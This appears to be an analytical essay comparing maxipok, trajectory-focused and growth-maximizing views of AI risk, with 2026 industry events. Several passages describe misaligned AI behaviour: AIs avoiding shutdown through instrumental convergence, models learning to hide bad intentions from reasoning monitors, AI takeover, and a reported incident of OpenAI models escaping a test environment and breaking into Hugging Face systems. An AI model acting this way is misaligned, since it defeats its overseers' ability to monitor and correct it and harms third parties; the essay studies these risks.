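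Pettigrew thinks even people who don't mind risk should give extra weight to the attitudes of people who do. He imagines a climber leading seven others roped to her. Three of the eight would rather turn back than risk a serious fall, and she can't consult them. He thinks she should descend, even though most of the group would go on. If the same principle applies to humanity's future, the attitudes of cautious people could make hastening extinction the right choice for everyone. He takes no position on whether to accept this or to conclude that something is wrong with the utilitarian assumptions behind it.

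Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue instead that the climber should turn back because she has no right to expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever the average attitude to risk. Häggström's objection to an AI launch was similar. The two also doubt that anyone can defer to the attitudes of future people, since those attitudes may depend on the decision. In their example, a parent could have one child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their thirties. The first would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk would favor having had the other.

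Their most practical reply is that people who fear a long miserable future can work against it directly, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism. Replacing a miserable future with a decent one is better than replacing it with extinction, regardless of how much anyone dislikes risk. Trying to end humanity might also backfire. Hardly anyone would agree to a peaceful end, so the attempt would probably involve weapons or environmental destruction, which could leave survivors with the miserable future it was supposed to prevent.

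Maxipok rules out Pettigrew's second charity at any level of risk aversion, because raising the chance of extinction lowers the chance of every OK future. But this result depends on treating a billion years of misery as no worse than a painless extinction. Someone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to put more effort into preventing lasting misery than maxipok recommends, even where the same effort would do more to prevent extinction.

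## Futures between catastrophe and success

Maxipok also treats all futures that escape catastrophe as equally good. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object to this in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from January 2026. They share Bostrom's concern for the long-run future, but think that someone who tries only to avoid catastrophe will miss other ways to improve that future and may sometimes make it worse.

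They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Px and Kx are the values after the action, and Pb and Kb are the values at the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action gains

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part before the plus sign, which the paper calls existential impact, comes from changing the chance of survival. The part after it, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if we survive.

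In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make some authoritarian control permanent, so that civilization was worth 5% less at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1, the government's effect is

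(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Suppose a government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but lower the value of survival from 1 to 0.95. Expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, but maxipok would still favor the government because, under maxipok, only the lower extinction risk counts. Judged by expected value, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

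The example depends on the loss lasting forever. If the government collapsed after a thousand years, following Maxipok would be right, because a 5% loss over that period would equal losing 50 years, while one percentage point in the probability of survival is worth ten million years of a billion-year future.

### Near worthless or near best

Maxipok is safe to follow if trajectory impact is always close to zero. MacAskill and Assadi think its supporters assume this because they accept a claim the paper calls Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one near worthless and one very good, with little in between, and nothing people do can move the future outside those clusters.

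A rough version of Dichotomy isn't enough, because a future worth 95% of the best would count as near-best by most standards, yet the 5% difference decides the world-government case. The paper therefore also assumes that people can change the chance of catastrophe by a meaningful amount and that futures within a cluster differ very little in value. If people can reduce the risk by only one percentage point, the good futures have to differ by much less than 1%.

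Dichotomy could be true if, as Bostrom suggested, reasonably good civilizations keep improving. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. On their reading, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90%. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of changing their mind, and would have no rivals to force an improvement.

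A better argument for convergence is that people run out of things to buy for themselves but can keep helping others as long as they have money. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y ÷ 1,000,000, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y is the dollars they spend on doing good. Another dollar spent on themselves adds about 1 ÷ x, while a dollar spent on doing good always adds 1 ÷ 1,000,000, so after spending a million on themselves they do better to give the rest away. With two million dollars they give half, and with a trillion they give 99.9999%. If future people are immensely rich and nearly all of them care at least a little about doing good, we should expect most of the universe's resources to go to doing good.

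MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies for their own sake. If only one person wants to be the richest alive, they can stop once they succeed, but a million people who all want this can compete forever. People who do spend their fortunes on moral goals may be wrong about morality, and might fill space with temples to their god.

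One commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, should pool their evidence and end up with similar moral beliefs. The theorems behind this idea usually assume that everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, which is a strong assumption in ethics. People could also agree and still be wrong, and a civilization united behind a serious moral mistake might itself be an existential catastrophe.

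A ceiling on total value is the obvious way to limit fanaticism, and it might also make Dichotomy hold. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people living in peace, with very little animal suffering. Few of us would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a world is near the ceiling, most civilizations that survive might reach that level.

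But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach and high enough that ours isn't already close to it. The ceiling might also make no practical difference. If the universe already contains vast numbers of lives, people on Earth can change the total only slightly, and a smooth value curve is almost straight over a small enough range.

Suffering causes more trouble for this defense. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, however bad it was to begin with. Someone facing the smaller hell should therefore gamble on a technology that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger only if the chance of ending it was above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as below 10%, which has the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

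There would then be a limit to how good the future could be, but no limit to how bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If one solar system of happy people is already close to the limit, filling all 10²² with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as utopia is good. Anyone who thought this had even a one in 10²² chance of happening would have to conclude that humanity's survival was bad on balance. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion by assuming risk aversion, but this argument doesn't need that assumption.

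A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that vast numbers of beings would have lives not worth living, unless someone had created them as a threat, because they could choose to die. But whoever controlled the beings might not give them that choice. The argument also works even if the chance of such a future is only one in 10²², so it's hard to answer by showing that such a future is unlikely. It's probably better to treat the result as a reason to doubt the theory.

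The remaining defense is that the best use of resources might be far better than everything else. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If it produced more than a thousand times as much value per unit of energy as other likely uses, a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. They point out that it isn't enough for most *possible* uses to be worthless, because people can deliberately choose the valuable ones. General Motors makes working cars even though most ways of arranging matter don't produce one.

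The evidence from human experience is mixed. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought on were worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too.

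The paper also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best experience possible, with neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years values the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times the best they have known. But nobody making this choice has had the best possible experience, and human brains didn't evolve for happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about valorium.

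### Dividing the stars

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some of them may want to make it. Star systems could be easy to defend, because an attacker would have to cross light-years and hit a target behind protective clouds of dust. The first division of space might then last indefinitely. The future could be worth anything from almost nothing to as much as the best possible future, depending on how much space went to the groups that want to make valorium.

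Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe (P) is 90%, and the share of resources that will go to groups who use them well (K) is 30%, while the other groups produce nothing of value. The expected value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible future, is then P × K. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.3% of the value of the best possible future, while raising K by one point adds 0.9%, or three times as much. In general, improving the future by raising K does more good, point for point, than raising the chance of survival whenever P is higher than K.

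Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, gives a more extreme example. The author, a blogger who works at Forethought, assumes a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are worth 1% as much, so K is about 0.11. Removing the entire risk of extinction would then gain about 1.1% of the best possible future, and so would raising the chance of a near-best future from 10% to 11.2%. (The post puts the equivalent change at 1.9%, which doesn't follow from these inputs.)

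The comparison leaves out how hard each change would be. Governments know some ways to make pandemics less likely, but nobody has shown how to make a near-best future 1.2 percentage points more likely. Readers of Forethought's newsletter have discussed this as the argument's most likely point of failure.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that dividing space among enough groups could support Dichotomy. With millions of independent territories, the good and bad ones would average out, and the average would be hard to influence, so preventing extinction before the division would matter most. The argument works if the groups choose their values independently. If most of them descend from a few countries, or rely on AI systems that a few companies trained, an early change could shift them all in the same direction.

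MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone split 50-50 between a view on which futures are dichotomous and one on which they are spread out should expect many futures in the middle. Dichotomy could still dominate if the best futures would be far better on the views that support it, as they might be if valorium exists. By the same reasoning, though, a view on which valorium is 100,000 times as good as other uses should count for more than one on which it is 1,000 times as good, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely. A view on which it is ten billion times as good should count for more still. This is again fanaticism, because views with a tiny chance of being right about ethics would dominate, just as tiny chances of survival did in the earlier case.

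### Whether anything else lasts

Maxipok could be right even without Dichotomy if catastrophes were the only events whose effects lasted. Wars, revolutions and dictatorships have always eventually given way to something else. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports a strong intuition that the effects of human actions usually "wash out", often within years, while extinction is clearly permanent.

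MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support maximizing the chance that some civilization originating from humans survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. That rule gives little reason to work on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), because an AI that took over and killed everyone would still be a civilization of human origin.

They also think that values, institutions or the distribution of power could become effectively permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. Unlike a human ruler, an AI that enforced a constitution could make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places, and check its goals against the original version. The initial division of space might also last, for the reasons above. Even a short dictatorship could matter if it came at the right time. A dictator who was secure for ten years might use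 that time to secure another twenty, get AGI during that period, and never have to give up power.

Forum readers have doubted both mechanisms. One points out that an AI would go on learning, which could change its plans and even the meaning of the concepts in its goals. Even a perfect backup of a constitution's wording might not settle whether "person" applies to a new kind of mind. The same reader adds that rational agents sometimes act at random, and over a long enough time a random act might let society escape. Hutchinson notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and suggests that later space probes might overtake the first ones, so whoever launched first wouldn't keep the territory.

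These are good reasons to doubt any particular forecast of permanence. But maxipok also depends on some permanence, because following it has enormous value only if the time of perils ends. Ben Millwood observes, in reply to Hutchinson, that people who expect it to end often appeal to space settlement. If spreading out protects humanity from extinction, it might protect ideas and social structures too. Thorstad's doubts apply to both kinds of permanence, though one can still think that survival is easier to make permanent than a constitution.

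MacAskill, also replying to Hutchinson, puts the chance that something by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at less than 1%. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization at over 50%, though he accepts that fewer such events have predictable effects. The first estimate is so low partly because he expects an AI that took over to settle space itself, and partly because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth. Bostrom would count many of these cases as existential catastrophes, so the 1% figure does not measure the risk maxipok is meant to reduce.

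### Whether maxipok can absorb the criticism

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, accepts much of the argument but thinks it is aimed at a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. The paper tests whether any action that achieves, say, 90% of the greatest possible benefit must also achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted that claim even when he broadly believed in maxipok. He would want practical guidance for finding something better before giving up a rule of thumb, and he thinks the paper shows only that better actions could exist.

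Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker Dichotomy, on which most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. This seems a fair defense against examples such as a permanent global tyranny, but it doesn't help with a world government that makes the future 5% worse. He also allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that does good things with its half and one that doesn't.

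*Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong post, accepts something close to Dichotomy but adds a second goal. It argues that a great future requires so many correct decisions that it would almost never come about by chance. Nearly all great futures must therefore come from a way of making decisions that notices and corrects its own mistakes, which the post calls good reflective governance. Once established, such a system would try to preserve itself, so its effects could last as long as those of a catastrophe. But nobody yet knows what such a system would require, and a government that tried to set it up early might make a flawed version permanent. The post recommends encouraging honesty and cooperation for now, without committing to a particular system.

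A reader of the *Against Maxipok* newsletter objects that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. People disagree about whether to slow AI down or to press on in the hope of solving alignment before someone builds a badly aligned system. Taking trajectory impact into account makes the choice harder, because people would also have to predict which option leads to better values.

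### A launch that everyone survives

An AI launch could meet maxipok's standard and still determine who holds power and which values last. Suppose one plan has a 3% risk of catastrophe and gives control to a small group whose rule would make the future half as good. Another has a 5% risk and keeps power widely shared. Maxipok favors the first plan because its risk is lower. But if a catastrophe is worth 0 and a future with shared power is worth 1, the first plan has an expected value of 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485, and the second has an expected value of 0.95.

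Differences in K can also change the best launch date. In the earlier launch model, with safety progress k, cost of delay e and background risk b, suppose that each year of waiting also improves the future after launch by a fraction g. The risk tolerance is then

(e + b − g) ÷ (k + e + b − g)

In the cosmic case, if each year of waiting makes the future 0.05% better, the best wait lengthens from 19 years to 24. An improvement of more than 0.1% a year outweighs the background risk, so waiting is worthwhile for as long as the improvement continues. But if each year of waiting makes the future 1% worse, perhaps because the officials enforcing the pause entrench themselves, the best wait drops to about two years. Nobody can measure g this precisely, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero, and even a small error in that assumption can matter as much as the risk of war.

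MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These challenges include the values of the first AI systems to reach human-level ability, the legal rights of digital minds, and the rules for claiming resources in space. Some of their proposals would delay permanent decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims in space or making major treaties expire unless governments renew them. Others would spread control of advanced AI among several countries and companies. Spreading control, like Verdon's plan to spread AI widely, could have good trajectory impact but bad existential impact.

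Hutchinson thinks longtermists have already moved some of their attention from extinction to extreme concentrations of power. She suggests they have done so because alignment looks more promising than many expected, because AI is advancing too fast for governments to keep up but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan a takeover, and because American government is in worse shape. She also worries that the change is partly fashion. When MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power. He notes that the sample is tiny, and estimates that misaligned AI still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and work from effective altruists and AI safety researchers.

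Growth maximization also leaves out K. A civilization's value depends on how many resources it uses and how much good it gets from each unit, but output and energy use measure only the resources. A change that doubled energy use but cut the good from each unit by three-quarters would halve the total value but still count as progress on the Kardashev scale.

Energy capture is a poor measure of the tyranny Verdon fears, because a tyrant could capture as much energy as a free society. He could answer that centralized societies adapt badly and grow slowly, but he would have to show that this still holds for a ruler with superintelligent advisers. Cowen's rule handles the problem better because its absolute rights exclude some terrible uses of wealth, though they don't determine what a rich civilization does with the rest.

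Accelerationists could borrow the argument that very rich people will eventually spend most of their money on doing good. If so, growth would improve how people use resources as well as increase the amount. But growth would also enrich people who want to collect galaxies or build temples. MacAskill has also speculated that the states of mind a being is most driven to repeat, such as compulsions, may not be the most pleasant. A future mind exploring new kinds of experience might enter such a state and never leave it, and civilization could end up using most of its energy on experiences that spread well but aren't especially good.

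## Different rules or different estimates of AI risk?

Maxipok and growth maximization give different advice in principle, but people who disagree about AI may be applying much the same rule to different forecasts of its risk. Émile Torres, who considers the two camps very close in outlook, attributes most of their disagreement to these forecasts in Truthdig.

Some accelerationists' statements fit the view that the two sides differ in their estimates of AI risk. Torres quotes Verdon putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and Andreessen saying that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". Some people who fear AI are as keen as accelerationists on other technology. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI.

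Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best example of how a changed estimate of AI risk can reverse someone's advice. In 2000 he founded an institute whose stated mission was to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. He later concluded that AI was likely to kill everyone, and he now wants a ban on developing it, though he seems to have kept most of his hopes for the future.

### Varying the estimate, then the rule

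The launch model can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the AI risk estimate. The table shows how long someone should wait before launching if, as before, safety research halves the danger from AI every five years and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year.

| AI risk if launched today | Maxipok | Future discounted at 1% a year | Only living people count | Ruin gets no weight |
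|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 2 years | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19 years | 2 years | none to 5 years | none |
| 50% | 31 years | 14 years | 9 to 17 years | none |

(The column for living people uses Bostrom's formula. The shorter waits assume that 2.5% of people die each year, and the longer ones 0.8%.)

If the risk is below about 0.7%, a follower of maxipok should launch at once, like everyone else in the table. So if Verdon means a risk that low when he says "near zero", his haste is no evidence of which rule he follows, because Bostrom would also hurry if he believed the same forecast.

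At 10%, though, the best wait ranges from zero to 19 years depending on the rule, so people who agreed on the risk could still disagree by almost two decades about when to launch. The last column probably doesn't describe anyone's actual view. Verdon and a colleague have written that the loss of consciousness from the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome", and they would presumably refuse to launch at 50%. But they haven't said what level of risk would make them refuse, so nobody can tell how far their rule is from Bostrom's.

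An estimate of AI risk also depends on what a person counts as a catastrophe, so two people who expect the same events can give different estimates. Verdon says e/acc wants to minimize existential risk to "life itself, as a whole". The founding notes, by beff, compare people who fear AI successors to a species that fears evolution will branch away from it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI replaces humanity, and that in nine out of ten such cases the machines would be conscious and flourishing. Someone who wants humans to survive puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, while someone who cares only about intelligent life puts it at 1%. Under maxipok, the first should wait 19 years and the second about two.

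This divides Verdon from most voters more than from Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk doesn't require biological humans to survive either.

According to Torres, accelerationists would still trust competition more than regulation even if they thought AGI was dangerous. Persuading Verdon that the risk is 10% might then just shift the argument to whether waiting makes AI safer. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe can still disagree about that, about how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI, and about how much speed, if any, would justify risking ruin.

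### People who expect danger and build anyway

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't fit Torres's account well. He has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" and estimates the risk from AI at far above zero, but he is building advanced AI as fast as he can.

IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (July 2026) reported that Musk accepts a 20% chance of annihilation by AI. He was speaking to the editor of The Economist, in an interview that 赵 describes in *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"). The editor asked whether Musk would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him, and he said he would. He added that AI and robots look unstoppable, that he couldn't stop them if he wanted to, and that people can only make a bad outcome less likely. He thinks the most likely result is great abundance by about 2036.

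These are two different reasons. A passenger could decline to board the rocket, but if AI is unstoppable, nobody can decline the gamble, and the 20% risk doesn't result from Musk's own decision. Under maxipok, whether he should build AI then depends on how much he changes the risk. If the risk is 20% without him and 19% with him, he should join in. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 21%, he should stay out. Musk gave no such comparison. A month later he offered another reason why his company must build powerful AI before others do, which Landymore (2026) apparently found impossible to follow in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*.

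To lower the risk, he wants the leading companies to discuss safety every week or two and to inspect one another's models, since government officials rarely have the technical knowledge to judge whether a model is ready for release. Rivals would have that knowledge and a motive to find faults, though they might also have a motive to report faults that don't exist.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include disasters well short of extinction, so his figure may not measure the same thing as Musk's. Anthropic's stated reason for building AI is much like Musk's second one. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

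Häggström finds this attitude nearly as alarming as Bostrom's calculations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses misalignment, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, yet insists on pressing ahead. He also rejects a well-known argument that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about its behavior turn out wrong.

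Häggström answers that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes these fears unlikely to come true, he owes everyone the details. That seems fair, because if nobody can predict an AI's behavior from first principles, nobody can predict that it will be good, and Amodei's experience would be a reason for wide uncertainty in both directions. Häggström has less support when he suggests that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. His evidence is mostly the essay's rousing last paragraph, and many cautious people end essays the same way.

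He also repeats the objection about consent that he made to Bostrom, this time against someone who could act on his own conclusions. A person who boards Musk's rocket chooses to risk their own life, but a company that launches a dangerous AI risks the lives of eight billion people without their consent.

In September 2026, two Anthropic employees made opposite decisions about whether to stay at the company while apparently agreeing about the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But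 he believes the company is trying its best, and he stayed.

Neither of them mentioned trillions of future lives, and with that estimate they didn't need to. A 10% chance of dying within ten years is about 1% a year, more than ten times the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The two probably disagreed about whether a careful person does more good inside such a company or outside it. Neither maxipok nor growth maximization settles that without a forecast of what the company would do in each case.

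### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has explained more fully than most why someone might want AI development to slow down and still keep building AI. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 6, Pachocki (2026) expects AI to start driving its own development within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for this. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards.

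But he is also directing OpenAI's research towards self-improving AI, because he considers this the only way to stay at the frontier. Two days after his essay appeared, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's claim that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is defense against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to use the best models to fix those systems' weaknesses. In the launch model's terms, he thinks the background risk is high and that OpenAI's models can lower it. This can justify haste even under maxipok. Someone who expects a 20% launch risk that halves every five years should still launch now if waiting would expose the world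 to more than about a 3.5% risk each year from something the launch would prevent.

That calculation fails if every developer makes it. If three developers each launch a system with an independent 20% risk of catastrophe because each fears the other two, the combined risk is 49%. Much of the danger Pachocki wants to defend against comes from other people's AI, so it would shrink if everyone slowed down.

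So he can consistently keep going while others do and still want everyone to stop. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Can't Let Silicon Valley's Talk of Braking AI Scare Us", 2026) argues that he contradicts himself, and that when someone says both that he must be fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will ever happen. The charge of contradiction isn't quite right, because people in a race can sincerely prefer that it end, but the prediction is harder to dismiss.

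Pachocki is less clear about whether waiting would make AI safer. He observes that safety methods have usually come from progress in AI. Developers learned to train models on human feedback while making them more useful, and they could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. If safety depends on better models, a complete halt would also stop much of the safety research.

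He also gives evidence for the opposite conclusion, saying that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use. Developers have to supervise those, which may teach a model to hide bad intentions. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write down and at solving problems without writing anything. Progress in AI has therefore produced safety tools and then weakened them, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger over the next few years.

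Pachocki hopes that an automated AI researcher will help with alignment. Huxiu asks how people could trust such a researcher when he admits that they can't fully understand the models they already have. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that an AI able to automate alignment research looks very similar to one able to improve itself. A company that hurries to automate alignment research may therefore build a self-improving AI even if it doesn't want one.

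Two commenters on the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* disagree about politics instead. One predicts that too few countries would support a pause, so its advocates would have to choose between a weak pause and none. The other answers that people raised the same objections to controlling nuclear weapons, which countries have mostly contained without a world government. Both could hold the same estimate of AI risk and follow maxipok strictly.

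National rivalry gives governments a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on a theory about the cosmic future. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". A commentary in Huxiu argues for much the same policy from China's side. It says that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that international audits and binding standards would write the leaders' advantage into law. China should therefore keep its own pace and aim to be good at safety. The commentary doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but Bessent and Huxiu could each cite the other's argument as proof of their own.

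One can test whether rivalry is someone's real reason by asking what they would do if everyone could verify that the other side had stopped. Someone who only fears losing should then be willing to stop too, while someone who wants growth for its own sake should want to continue, and might even welcome the chance to get further ahead. Bessent's statement suggests a fear of losing, though one sentence to reporters is weak evidence of what a government would do. Verdon avoids the question by predicting that both sides would cheat.

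### Bans and acceptable risk

Not everyone who wants a ban needs maxipok to justify it. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. In Bostrom's simplest calculation for people alive today, a launch is worthwhile only if the risk of death is below 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk above that limit, so their estimate would rule out a launch even if future lives were not counted.

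The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Someone could sign this with almost any estimate of the risk above zero. The statement doesn't specify how safe superintelligence would have to be, which is probably one reason such a wide range of people could sign it.

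Surveys more often cover how likely people think a disaster is than how much risk of one they would accept. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. If risk estimates alone determined which pace they preferred, one would expect the two answers to be closely related, and it would be useful to know how closely they were.

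An American poll published with the Future of Life Institute's statement comes closer to measuring acceptable risk. Of 2,000 adults, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. But nothing so complicated is ever strictly proven safe, and respondents may have had in mind any standard from the safety of an airliner to that of a new medicine. The institute also campaigns for regulation, and respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned cures for ageing.

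A better survey would ask people whether they would accept a specific bargain, such as a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a good chance of living for centuries. It would then offer the same benefits ten years later at half the risk. The answers would show whether people object to the risk itself or to taking it sooner than necessary. Musk has in effect accepted the first bargain at a 20% risk, but his answer shouldn't be taken as typical.

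### What people said when they slowed down

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that staff had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI paused part of its work on frontier models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cites this incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical in its safety rules.

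Outsiders disagreed about how to interpret such moves. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, calls the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was more suspicious of what AI companies say about safety in general. He wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in several states. That lobbying seems at odds with the essay by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which suggests that outside auditors could enforce safety standards.

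OpenAI stopped again on September 20, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, which ended on October 1, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported one lasting change in October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company now also reviews each model before its staff can use it and again before public release.

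Eleven days is a very short wait in the launch model. If safety research halved the danger every five years, a 10% risk would fall to about 9.96% in that time. The pause was useful if it let engineers repair particular faults before the next run, as an airline might ground its planes after finding a cracked part. An airline doesn't need a view about the far future to do this, because it already wants to avoid killing passengers, being sued and losing customers.

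A follower of maxipok would support the same pause, and so would a growth maximizer who worried that a serious accident would lead to regulation of the whole industry. OpenAI said it paused because of specific failures and weaknesses in its safeguards. Those reasons, the length of the pause and the return to training on October 1 don't show whether the company agrees with Bostrom or Verdon.

President Trump's remarks over the same months are at least as hard to assign to a rule. In September the Associated Press reported that he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", which puts the risk at roughly zero. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI has bad elements that need careful management but that his government opposes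 "any form of robust regulation". He may have come to think AI is more dangerous, or he may have noticed that voters think so. His condition, like Bessent's, was about China, and it would restrict safety rules at almost any estimate of the risk.

The most direct attempt to stop development in 2026 also made little use of either rule. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, to block further work on the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. A court can consider whether a business is treating people unfairly without estimating how large humanity's future might be. But the suit also gives executives a new reason to keep their estimates of the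 danger private. If they do, it will be harder to tell whether they disagree with their critics about how great the danger is or about how much risk is worth accepting.
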